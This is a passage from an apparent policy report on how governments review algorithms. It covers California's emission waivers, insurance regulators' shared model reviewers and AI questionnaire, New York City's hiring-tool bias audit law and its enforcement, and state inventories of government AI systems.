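On June 12, 2025, President Trump signed three resolutions that canceled federal approval for some of California's newest rules. One rule would have required electric vehicles to make up 35% of new cars sold in 2026 and 100% in 2035, according to Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025). The others covered sales of cleaner trucks and nitrogen oxide emissions from heavy-duty engines. Congress passed the resolutions under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority overturn recent federal rules.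 The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, and the Senate parliamentarian had concluded that the act didn't apply to these waivers.

The resolutions left CARB's laboratory and its power to charge fees in place but created doubt about which standards it could enforce. CARB brought back its earlier standards as an emergency measure and made them permanent in March 2026. Manufacturers argued in court that the earlier certification requirements were "defunct", according to Heavy Duty Trucking. In October 2025 another federal judge temporarily stopped CARB from enforcing an agreement in which truck makers had promised to follow its standards. CARB's ordinary work continued, and that November it was still setting certification fees for the coming year (CARB 2025).

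The effect on staffing is harder to judge because the governor proposed his 2025–26 budget before Congress acted. The budget included 32.5 permanent posts for rules on zero-emission truck fleets and airport shuttles. California has since withdrawn its request for a federal waiver covering the fleet rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver*. Some of those employees may now need different work, and an agency of 2,000 people can reassign them more easily than a unit of ten could.

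California and ten other states sued on the day Trump signed the resolutions. At a hearing in February 2026, Judge Haywood Gilliam suggested that California's argument was legally untested but saw "some irregularity" in how Congress had acted, according to California Insider's *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress*. In July an appeals court let three groups representing carmakers and dealers join the case. The Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States* showed no decision on the states' main claims as of late October.

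Meanwhile, the EPA tried to use the same method against older waivers. In June 2026 it reclassified four of them as rules and sent them to Congress, and in July it moved to reclassify two more. California sued again, and on September 2 Judge Howell ordered the EPA to withdraw or correct the reclassifications while the case continues. The EPA said it was considering an appeal, according to Inside Climate News' *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California's Vehicle Pollution Standards*. Shepardson (2026) reported in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* that if the administration wins, California will indefinitely lose the power to regulate tailpipe emissions. CARB would still have its $419 million laboratory, but much less authority to act on what its engineers find.

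## Insurance departments and their shared model reviewers

State insurance regulators routinely check statistical models. A car insurer's pricing model turns facts about a driver into a premium, much as a hiring tool turns an application into a score. Many insurance departments have nobody who can check such a model, so they borrow reviewers from their national association. These reviewers don't test models for racial bias and can't reject them, but they are probably the best existing example of states sharing technical staff.

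### How an insurer files a pricing model

Car and home insurers generally have to file their rates with the state insurance department, with supporting evidence. In some states, the department must approve the rates before insurers can charge them, while in others, insurers can start charging them before the department reviews the filing. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) is a nonprofit run by the states' chief insurance regulators. In the draft of its manual for reviewing models, NAIC (2025) notes that state laws typically forbid rates that are inadequate, excessive or unfairly discriminatory. Regulators usually accept a price difference as fair if it reflects a difference in expected cost.

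Most models behind car and home insurance rates are generalized linear models, which estimate how several characteristics together affect an outcome such as the cost of claims. Imagine one that uses only age and credit history:

log(expected claims per year, in dollars) = 6.20 + 0.47 × (under 25) + 0.54 × (poor credit)

Each term in parentheses is 1 if it applies to the driver and 0 if it doesn't. A driver 25 or older with good credit has expected claims of e^6.20, or about $493 a year. Because the model works with logarithms, each characteristic multiplies expected claims. Being under 25 multiplies them by 1.60 and poor credit by 1.72, so a young driver with poor credit has expected claims of about $1,350 a year. The insurer then adds its expenses and profit.

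The credit factor is realistic. InsuranceNewsNet's *Colorado Law Bars Insurance Discrimination By Data* reported that basic car insurance cost an average of $592 for drivers with excellent credit and $1,020 for drivers with poor credit, even if they had a perfect driving record.

### What the reviewer checks

The reviewer starts by asking how the insurer built the model. In a checklist, the Arizona Department of Insurance and Financial Institutions asks what the model predicts, who built it and what their qualifications are, whether it updates an earlier model, and whether it relies on anyone else's models. Reviewers can ask for more detail if they need it, but NAIC guidance reserves the most detailed requests for cases where the reviewer has serious concerns about the rates.

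For each variable, the reviewer asks whether state law allows it and whether it predicts claims. In the example, suppose the estimate of 0.54 for poor credit has a standard error of 0.05. The true factor then probably lies between 1.56 and 1.90, which is good evidence that drivers with poor credit cost more. If the insurer had few customers with poor credit, the standard error might be 0.30 and the range 0.96 to 3.10. That range includes 1, so the data would be consistent with poor credit making no difference, and the reviewer should object to a 72% surcharge.

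Checking the data means finding out where the records came from and what the insurer did to them. If a hailstorm destroyed hundreds of cars in one town, leaving those claims in the data could make every driver there look like a bad risk. Missing records are harder to deal with. NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force August 11, 2025, Minutes* (2025) record an argument about missing records between Michael McKenney, a Pennsylvania regulator, and Roosevelt Mosley, an actuary invited to speak by an insurers' group.

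McKenney described a discount that multiplies the premium by 0.97 for customers who qualify and by 1.00 for everyone else. If the insurer doesn't know whether someone qualifies, using 1.00 treats them as if they don't. Mosley preferred the average of the two factors, which is 0.985 if the groups are the same size. The choice changes a $1,000 premium by only $15, but a modern pricing plan can have dozens of variables. McKenney also asked whether an insurer should use a variable that is missing for one customer in four. Mosley replied that the other three would get more accurate prices. No statistical test can settle whether to use such a variable, so the department needs someone who understands the model well enough to argue the question.

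A reviewer can ask the insurer to group drivers by predicted cost and compare the predictions with each group's claims, using records that the insurer did not use to build the model. The reviewer also compares the model's estimates with the factors in the filing, because insurers may adjust them. An insurer that files 1.90 when the model's estimate is 1.72 should have a good reason. Finally, the reviewer looks at how much individual customers' premiums would change.

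This is close to audit checking, and the reviewer does it mostly from the insurer's documents, charts and spreadsheets. The method suits generalized linear models because each characteristic has a number that a reviewer can read and question. A neural network has no single number for a characteristic such as poor credit, so a reviewer would have to learn its effect by changing the inputs and seeing how the price changes.

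### How the shared reviewers work

By 2020, many state insurance departments had no actuary on staff and little money to hire an outside one, according to a white paper included in the NAIC manual. The association began working on shared reviews in 2018. In 2019, it used existing staff and a consulting actuary to develop a review process and set up a confidential database of reports.

A state that wants help signs an agreement with the association. The state pays nothing for reviews or for access to the database, and it can leave with 30 days' notice. Before asking for a review, the state's regulator checks whether the database already has a report on the model. If not, the regulator collects the insurer's documents and sends them to the association, which replies within two business days with a date for finishing the work. The report goes to the state and then into the database for other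 participating states to read.

Some states with their own modeling expert sign the agreement in case that person resigns. It gives a small unit whose members can't replace one another a cheap backup.

The state keeps all the legal authority. The association's staff don't recommend accepting or rejecting a model, and they don't analyze whether it has a worse effect on one racial group than another. Someone in the state still has to read a technical report, apply state law and defend the decision. If the state wants the association's help at a hearing, it has to pay for it.

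The numbers of reviewers and completed reviews are hard to find, and the association doesn't release the list of participating states. The draft manual shows that demand is high enough to need rationing. It limits each state to two new models a month and gives priority to states that have made fewer requests. It also limits the work to the 20 largest insurance groups and to vendors operating in at least ten states, with some exceptions for innovative models. It reserves at least four openings a month for states with short legal deadlines, so the team can presumably handle more than four new models a month.

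The review team's cost is also hard to separate from the rest of the association's budget. For 2026, NAIC (2025) budgeted $186.3 million in operating expenses, including $109.4 million for salaries and benefits. Salaries and benefits average about $190,000 for each of its 576 positions, close to the $196,000 assumed earlier for an AI evaluator, although many of these employees do different work. The budget added 17 positions, none of them described as a reviewer of rate models.

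States contribute very little of this money. Their membership payments were expected to bring in $2.6 million, compared with $51.6 million from database filing fees. Insurers pay these fees, which rise with their premiums. As with fees at California's air regulator, an insurer can't avoid paying by choosing a more lenient reviewer. Small states therefore get expert help that their legislatures would probably never fund.

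Insurers and consumer advocates want different changes. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, a trade group, supported the aim of faster reviews but asked for a list of participating states and stronger protection for insurers' confidential data, according to NAIC. At the same meeting, Michael DeLong of the Consumer Federation of America complained that customers can't see or correct the information that many insurers use to score them, and he wanted insurers to explain the scores and let people challenge mistakes. The shared reports don't help customers do this, because only regulators can read them.

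### The AI questionnaire and its 2026 pilot

Insurers also use AI to handle claims, detect fraud and answer customers, and most of these systems never appear in a rate filing. To find out about them, the association drafted an AI Systems Evaluation Tool, later renamed the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. The tool is a set of questions for state examiners to send to insurers and doesn't involve testing the systems.

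Twelve states joined a pilot in 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Their officials had conferred almost weekly since March, according to NAIC (2026). Some states sent the questions as part of examinations already planned, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire. In April, Bressler's *Technological Advancements Are Top of Mind at the NAIC* (2026) reported that states had generally approached insurers based in their own state.

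The questionnaire has four parts. The first asks how many AI systems the insurer uses in each area of its business, and how many of them directly affect consumers or materially affect its finances. The insurer in the pricing example would count one generalized linear model under ratemaking. The second part asks how the insurer governs its AI, including whether anyone independent of the developers tests it and whether a person reviews its decisions. The other two cover high-risk models and the data the models use. An examiner can stop after the first part if the answers suggest little risk.

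Insurers' trade groups criticized the tool before the pilot started, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC group nearly set to kick off pilot test*. Part of the dispute was about how exact the answers had to be. NOLHGA (2026) reported that Iowa was willing to let insurers give a range instead of an exact number of systems, or provide much the same information in a different format. Virginia opposed both ideas. By August the draft let insurers offer their own inventories of AI systems in place of the first part, so they seem to have won at least some of the flexibility they wanted.

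A bigger weakness is that the draft lets regulators rely on an insurer's own threshold for which systems are material. The insurer has to explain the threshold, but an examiner who doesn't know which systems fall below it will have trouble judging whether it is reasonable.

The results published by August were about the questionnaire itself. Regulators clarified definitions and changed how the questionnaire handles generalized linear models. They planned two more rounds of public comment before a vote at the association's autumn meeting. The insurers' answers are confidential, and the association reported no findings about whether their AI systems were accurate or fair. Scott Kosnoff, a lawyer quoted in Law Week Colorado's *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot*, thought regulators mostly wanted to "get smart about how insurers are using AI". That is a sensible first step. California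 was still at that stage in November, when it asked insurers for information on their AI use and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

Better questions give regulators only part of the evidence they need. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a company that rates insurers' financial strength, told the regulators in August that the most consistent answer he gets about AI governance is that a human is in the loop, but that he hears this mostly in conversation and has seen little documentation. He suggested asking for an example of a person challenging the system's result, changing it or stopping the process. An insurer can't answer that by pointing to its AI policy, but one good example doesn't show how often reviewers catch mistakes.

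### Colorado's law on insurers' algorithms

Colorado passed a law on insurers' algorithms in 2021, three years before it passed a general AI law that it later replaced. Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) summarizes the insurance law as a ban on unfair discrimination by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. The ban covers insurers' use of outside consumer data, algorithms and predictive models, under rules that the insurance commissioner writes.

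An ordinary rate review can miss the problem this law addresses. Suppose the credit factor of 1.72 is accurate, and 30% of drivers in one racial group have poor credit compared with 15% in another. If the groups are otherwise alike, the first will pay about 10% more on average. Because credit predicts claims, a conventional reviewer might not object. Someone has to measure the difference before anyone can decide whether it is unfair, which is partly a legal question.

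In Colorado, insurers test their own models. The state's first regulation, adopted in 2023, required life insurers to set up a governance system for their models that included testing for unfair discrimination, according to JD Supra. Insurers must show the state's Division of Insurance how they test their data and tools, GovTech reported. An amended regulation from the Colorado Division of Insurance (2025) extended the governance requirements to private car insurance and health plans.

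Detailed rules for the tests have taken longer. Locke Lord's *Colorado Exposes Draft Life Insurance AI Data Testing Regulations for Unfair Discrimination* (2023) describes a draft covering decisions about whom to insure. After the governance rules had taken effect, Milliman, an actuarial firm, noted that Colorado still hadn't finalized the testing rule. Without a common method, two insurers could test similar models differently and both report finding nothing wrong.

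The method matters because insurers often don't know their customers' race and have to estimate it, for example from names and addresses. Suppose an insurer accepts 90% of applicants from one group and 80% from another, but a fifth of the people it assigns to each group really belong to the other. The measured rates would be 88% and 82%, so a ten-point gap would look like a six-point one. A reviewer who saw only the final result might think the insurer was treating the two groups much more equally than it was.

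The number of Colorado officials who check this work isn't readily available, and neither are any results from the insurers' tests. The division has kept some of its expertise. Jason Lapham, its policy director for big data and AI in 2023, still represented Colorado at the association's AI meeting in August 2026. He has stayed longer than the typical state CIO, but one policy director can't check every insurer's tests.

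### What insurance departments do, and what others could copy

| Activity | Who tests the model | Work done by regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing pricing models | Insurer | Audit checking |
| AI questionnaire | Insurer, if anyone | Document review |
| Colorado's algorithm law | Insurer | Document review, perhaps some audit checking |

Regulators do little outcome testing in any of these activities, and nothing like hands-on testing of a frontier model. Someone who can check a generalized linear model could learn to compare outcomes between racial groups fairly quickly, so missing data and disagreement about what counts as unfair are more likely obstacles than lack of skill. A state with a good actuary could probably do more if its law required insurers to hand over the data.

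Sharing reviewers would also make sense for other kinds of AI, as long as states use many of the same products. Suppose 20 small states split the cost of a ten-person unit. If the unit's operating cost per post matched that of California's air regulator, each state would pay $140,000 a year, about half the cost of one post. If each state wanted to check 12 hiring or benefits tools a year and no two states used the same ones, the unit would have to do 240 reviews, or 24 per person. If each tool were used by ten of the states, the unit would have to do only 24 reviews in total.

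States that pooled reviewers for AI tools would find it harder to get access to the tools than to pay the reviewers. An insurer has to file information about its rates in each state, and the states' laws use similar standards, so one report is useful to many regulators. A company selling a hiring tool usually doesn't have to file anything. The states in a pool could all require vendors to provide the same documents whenever a government buys AI. To review tools that private employers use, the states would need new laws, including rules on sharing confidential information with one another.

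The states would also have to decide how much power to give the pool. The insurance association could start quickly because its reviewers only give technical help. The interstate insurance compact is a stronger form of pooling that sets up a joint commission, but each state's legislature had to pass a law to join. The association started looking for volunteers in 2003, and the 26th state had signed on by June 2006, according to Insurance Journal (2006). The compact charges registration and filing fees, but it also needed financial support from the association, and the two restructured the compact's debt in 2020, according to Insurance Compact. States that want help with AI soon would do better to start with a contract.

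Each state would still need at least one person who could understand and question the pool's reports. That person could also collect local data for outcome testing. An AI pool should also do the bias analysis that the insurance reviewers leave out, because bias is often the main reason to review a hiring tool. The pool would be more useful if it published at least a summary of each report. Vendors would lose some secrecy, but employers could avoid bad tools, and states outside the pool could learn from its work.

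## New York City's law on automated hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to hire an independent auditor every year to check certain hiring tools for bias. It was the first law in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded. Unlike insurers, which have to file their pricing models with regulators, employers don't send the city anything, so officials have to find an audit before they can check it.

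### What the law requires

The City Council passed the law in November 2021. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, classify or recommend people for hiring or promotion. The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and it does not cover tools such as spreadsheets and junk email filters. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which also licenses businesses and enforces sick-leave and scheduling laws, wrote the detailed rules. The department began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023, after two rounds of public comment.

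An employer may use a covered tool only if an auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results online. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, and name the qualifications and characteristics it will assess. The notice has to explain how to request another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

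A first violation costs up to $500, and later ones cost $500 to $1,500. Each day of illegal use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, although the law doesn't make clear whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting.

The auditor must not have helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The rules set no technical qualifications for auditors, whereas California's SB 813 has the state decide which private bodies may assess AI systems. The company under scrutiny can choose the auditor, as with voting machines.

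The law also doesn't ban biased tools. In one example from the city's rules, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men. Local Law 144 would let the employer post those figures and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

### What the impact ratio can't show

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. Each ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool passes 30% of one group and 20% of another, the second group's ratio is 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67. That is below the four-fifths (0.80) threshold, but the ratio alone doesn't show whether the gap could be due to chance.

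| Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio | Could chance explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.67 | Easily |
| 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.67 | Possibly (a gap this large would turn up about once in ten tries) |
| 300 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 | 0.67 | Almost certainly not |

The rules require employers to publish the number of applicants, so a reader who knows some statistics can do this test. But the summary doesn't show why the groups differ. A ratio of 0.67 could come from a biased tool or from a difference in the share of each group that holds a required license. A ratio near 1.00 also doesn't show that the tool works well, since picking applicants at random would produce a similar ratio.

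For tools that score applicants, the rules compare the share of each group scoring above the median. This can miss bias near the top, where employers usually choose. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and half of each group score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews the 100 highest scorers and 70 of them are men, then 14% of the men and 6% of the women get interviews, a ratio of 0.43.

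Missing data can matter just as much. In another of the city's examples, the tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.84. The auditor leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the true ratio would be below 0.8.

Employers can share an audit that pools data from several companies, so the ratio may mostly describe other companies' applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors may leave out certain periods of data if they disclose the omission, and that the rules don't specify how auditors should get access to the algorithm or what evidence they should collect. The audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity. The first federal settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants,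 which a Local Law 144 audit wouldn't have measured.

The calculations are fairly easy to automate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software their audit firm built to do this, but they list data reliability and the limits of the required metrics among the problems they met. A city employee who checks audits therefore needs to spend most of the time examining where the numbers came from.

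### Few employers posted anything

Two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that he had found published audit results from only five companies, even with tips from lawyers and auditors. In *Null Compliance*, a much larger study, 155 students acting as job seekers searched for the required documents from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

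The 95% of employers for which the students found no audit didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool, or may have used one that the law doesn't cover. Others may have sent notices by email or posted an audit where the students couldn't find it. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

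Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. That could mean the tools were fair, but employers with bad results also had a good reason not to publish them. A published ratio of 0.6 could help someone sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit might cost the employer far more than a fine for not publishing.

### The state's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. State auditors interviewed staff at the enforcing agency, the city's technology office and its human rights commission, read the agency's procedures, and made test complaints, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for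 employers* (2026) reported that the auditors called the enforcement system "ineffective".

The agency had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the auditor's independence, the quality of the audit, its data and methods, or how the company had posted it. One company could account for several of these. But even if half of them were mistakes, city staff would have missed most of the real violations.

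The 32 companies were also an unusually cooperative group, drawn from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that had identified employers with published audits. Checking them couldn't show how many other employers should have posted an audit but didn't.

DLA Piper reports that in these reviews the agency did not use its formal "Enforcement Workbook" for judging possible violations or consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, though both were available. That looks like a management failure at least as much as a staffing problem.

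The agency received only two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a company's blog post. The post also says that state auditors made 12 test calls to the city's 311 hotline. Operators sent nine of them to the wrong place and told one caller to complain to the employer. Twelve calls are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, but the hotline was clearly unreliable. The agency hadn't investigated why so few people complained.

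### What the city did next

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and relied on complaints because it had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. Timko and Schmidt report that it promised to train staff, track complaints, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renewed their audits each year. It also agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools.

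The agency declined to study the low number of complaints or to set up a process for finding violators that nobody had complained about. It also wouldn't commit to investigating all the potential violations that state auditors had found, so the public may never learn how many were real. Its claim that violations aren't widespread is hard to take seriously because it had hardly looked for them.

Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the agency's commissioner in January 2026. About two months later, he told a budget hearing that the agency had a budget of $73.4 million, 484 authorized posts and 425 employees, of whom 387 did the agency's own work. It had about 40 enforcement lawyers and was under a hiring freeze, according to Hearing Hearings' *FY 2027 Preliminary Budget Hearing*. By November, Mayor Zohran Mamdani had expanded the agency's budget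 and staff, and it had a new Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

Two job advertisements from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection show what the city pays. *Data Scientist* (2026), for a post in worker protection, offered $87,743 to $100,904. *Technologist* (2026), for a post in the new division, offered $98,159 to $128,995, a range whose midpoint is about 19% below that of Britain's AI Security Institute. The agency wanted a technologist who could interpret source code and would help investigators obtain and analyze companies' data, which is close to the work of checking audits.

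The city avoided some of the usual hiring obstacles because the technologist post had no exam and used an existing research scientist classification. But that classification requires a master's degree and at least two years' experience, which rules out many self-taught programmers. New employees also generally have to become city residents within 90 days.

It is hard to find how many technical staff work on Local Law 144, how long they stay, or any case the city brought under the law in 2026. In the autumn, Levine outlined an AI strategy that emphasized enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how automated tools affect employees.

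### Would more staff have been enough?

More staff would have helped least with checking the audits that employers had already posted, because one person could check all 32 in about eight months, even at a week per audit. Finding many of the problems also takes care more than advanced training. For example, one table in the city's own rules shows a tool selecting 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants, while the next, which splits applicants by sex, shows it selecting 172 of 395. The second table has 32 fewer selections but only 13 fewer applicants, so the missing applicants can't explain the difference. With the second table's figures, the impact ratio for Hispanic applicants would be 0.84 instead of the printed 0.97.

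Anyone who added up the columns could find that error. Checking whether an auditor had excluded the wrong records requires a data scientist with access to the records, but employers have to publish only a summary. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, although it describes that power mainly in connection with consumer law.

Better handling of complaints wouldn't have produced many more cases either. If the hotline lost three-quarters of complaints and two got through, people made about eight complaints in two years, in a city of 8.5 million. Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, and an employer that ignores the law won't notify them that it uses such software. A complaint system works much better for unpaid wages, because workers can see their own paychecks.

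The agency could instead search for violators itself. *Null Compliance* argues that the law gives the agency no power to investigate proactively, but state auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement. Both may be right, since officials can read employers' websites and ask questions without special powers, but might need such powers if an employer refuses to answer.

Under the agency's rules, the law covers a hiring tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview and a written test 30% each, the law covers the tool. If the employer then raises the interview to 40% and lowers the test to 20%, the score no longer outweighs every other criterion, and the employer can stop auditing the same software. An employer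 with no written weights can claim that its tool isn't covered because recruiters consider everything.

Extra investigators would be most useful here, because someone has to interview recruiters and watch them use the tool. In the 2024 study, the students could find no audit for 373 of the 391 employers. At a week each, investigating those 373 would take one person about seven and a half years. Doing it in one year would cost about $1.2 million, using the midpoint of the technologist's salary range and adding 40% for benefits and overheads. The agency could afford that, since it is less than 2% of the early 2026 budget, but the city has far more than 391 employers.

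New staff might not work on hiring tools anyway. In December 2024 the agency had 36 people, including data scientists, enforcing its worker protection laws, and it divided their time among sick leave, scheduling and delivery workers, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Staffing allocation for delivery worker protection enforcement* (2024). It later won a $38.9 million settlement from Starbucks over scheduling. A manager who must choose between pursuing another case like that and making a company post a table of impact ratios will usually, and understandably, choose the first.

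More staff alone would probably have caught more errors in posted audits, but would not have explained most of the cases where employers posted nothing. A cheaper change would be to require every large employer to tell the city which hiring tools it uses and, if it claims an exemption, how much weight it gives those tools. Staff could then check a sample of the answers. This requirement might need a new law, but the agency wrote the narrow definition of covered tools itself and could presumably widen it through its own rules.

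## Governments checking the AI they use: New York, California and Amsterdam

New York City can't easily find out which employers use hiring software, but a government should at least know what software its own agencies use. That software should also be the easiest to evaluate, because the government can order staff to cooperate and has a legal right to most of the records. Yet New York and California have mostly asked agencies to describe their own AI, and the answers have been incomplete. Amsterdam tested a model on real welfare applications, couldn't show that it was fair, and abandoned it.

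### New York State's audit of four agencies

In April 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of AI at four state agencies. The audit covered January 2019 to November 2024, according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. DiNapoli's office is independent of the agencies it audits, and it later audited New York City's hiring-tool law.

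The auditors found that the state had no list of the AI its agencies used. The state's eight-page AI policy had two sentences about managing bias. DiNapoli complained in Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025) that the policy also left agencies free to decide what counted as responsible use. None of the four agencies had regularly checked whether its AI was accurate or biased.

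Tina Kim, the deputy comptroller in charge of auditing state agencies, described the individual systems in WRGB's *Comptroller*.

| Agency | System | Auditors' concern | Agency's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office for the Aging | AI companion for lonely older people | The company owns the data from the conversations | Hadn't known about the state policy and thought it didn't apply, but agreed to act |
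| Corrections | Voice recognition on prisoners' phone calls | No records showing whether it misidentifies some groups more often | Accepted the recommendations |
| Motor Vehicles | Facial recognition to catch license fraud | The agency didn't count it as AI, so it skipped the agency's own controls | Disagreed that it was AI |
| Transportation | Three pilot projects | Unclear whether they were AI at all | Agreed with the recommendations |

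The auditors reached these findings by comparing policies, contracts and records with what the state's policy seemed to require, without needing to run the software. From these documents, they could show that the corrections department didn't know whether its voice software was biased, but they couldn't determine whether the software was biased.

The department could have collected much of the evidence with little extra work. Kim said it already had someone checking the software's matches but didn't keep the data needed to compare groups. Recording each result and the prisoner's race would have shown whether the software wrongly flagged calls from some racial groups more often than others.

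Kim thought Motor Vehicles had the best AI program of the four. It had written procedures for testing a separate system that reads documents, but such procedures don't help when the agency has defined a system as something other than AI.

### What the state's inventory left out

New York published its first AI inventory on December 30, 2025. Only 13 of roughly 100 agencies appeared in it, according to New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026). Those agencies listed 19 programs, ranging from Google Translate to companion robots. The Office of Information Technology Services, which compiled the list, warned that it hadn't independently validated the entries.

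The Department of Motor Vehicles listed two AI tools in the inventory but left out its facial recognition, even though the auditors had said eight months earlier that the state's definition clearly covered it. The State Police weren't on the list, although contract records show that they use Dataminr, an AI tool that monitors for threats. The inventory also omitted chatbots at seven county social services departments.

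Some of these gaps may be legitimate, because the inventory excludes purely internal tools and agencies can ask the state to withhold an entry for privacy or safety reasons. But the state hasn't said how many entries it withheld, so the public can't tell whether a missing system is exempt, withheld or forgotten. Job applicants in New York City face a similar problem when they can't find an employer's bias audit. The office's director, Dru Rai, told legislators that the list was probably "smaller than it should be".

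An agency can list a system that no one outside the agency has tested. The Labor Department matches job seekers with jobs using Eightfold, a hiring platform that faces a lawsuit over how it screens applicants. The department did its own risk assessment. When a senator asked Rai how his office was managing the risk, he replied that agencies "are responsible for taking the risk".

The state's updated policy of June 2026 shifts more responsibility to agencies, which now assess risks largely on their own. Some, including the Labor Department, no longer have to work with the technology office. This reduces the office's workload, but agencies without technical staff now have less help. A spokesman said the office had given agencies more training and documentation for the next inventory, due at the end of December 2026.

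### New York City, three years after its first audit

DiNapoli's office audited New York City's AI governance in 2023, looking at agencies such as the police and the child welfare service, and made three recommendations. In August 2026 it reported that the city had only partly carried out each of them, according to Smart Cities Dive. The city had defined AI, set up a steering committee and begun a process for assessing risks. It still had no complete inventory of its AI systems and hadn't finished procedures for checking data quality or monitoring accuracy and bias.

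The city replied that its annual report in March had listed a record number of algorithmic tools, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The record could reflect better reporting or just more tools, and agencies still decide what to report.

The city may soon have staff who can do more. City Council laws require an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June 2026, to analyze agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and handle complaints. City Hall said over the summer that the budget included six positions, but by early September it had announced nothing more about the office's work. With the turnover and hiring delays assumed earlier for an evaluation unit, six positions would provide the equivalent of about 4.5 productive employees for the whole city government.

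### How California found no high-risk systems

California's AB 302, signed in October 2023, requires the state's Department of Technology to make an annual inventory of "high-risk automated decision systems". These systems assist or replace human judgment in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, such as those about housing, education, jobs, credit, health care or criminal justice. The law covers state agencies and the California State University, but not the University of California, the legislature or the courts.

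For the first inventory, the California Department of Technology emailed 204 agencies a form with the legal definition of a high-risk system and asked their chief information officers to list any systems that met it. It sent weekly reminders, and 198 agencies replied. None reported a high-risk system, according to the department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025).

This was hard to believe, because there were several prominent counterexamples, as sources told the news site CalMatters at the time in a story that Stocktonia (2026) republished. The clearest are in the prisons, where state regulations require staff to use software that scores people's risk of reoffending. Both the corrections department and the agency that pays unemployment benefits had answered the survey.

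The department's report doesn't explain the result, which was probably due to the method. Each agency decided whether its own software met a legal definition, and reporting a system could only bring extra work and attention. An official might also have reasoned that software didn't count if a person made the final decision, even though the law covers systems that only assist. The department described no attempt to check the agencies' answers.

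The second inventory, released in June 2026, listed six systems in use. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) noted in its headline that the state had failed to report some of them the year before.

| System in use | Agency | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections | Scores prisoners' needs to guide their rehabilitation plans |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections | Predicts whether someone will be arrested for a felony within three years of release |
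| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections | Recommends penalties for parole violations and whether to end parole |
| Proctorio | State University | Flags possible cheating in online exams |
| Turnitin's AI detector | State University | Flags essays that AI may have written |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detection | Employment | Scores unemployment claims for fraud risk |

It also included a system still in development, which checks whether cannabis packaging appeals to children, and an abandoned experiment in screening job applications.

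The California Department of Technology had improved its method. It surveyed 182 agencies and interviewed those that reported a high-risk system, according to its *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026). Six agencies then withdrew seven systems. Most of the withdrawals look reasonable, since they involved things like traffic research and a cybersecurity tool.

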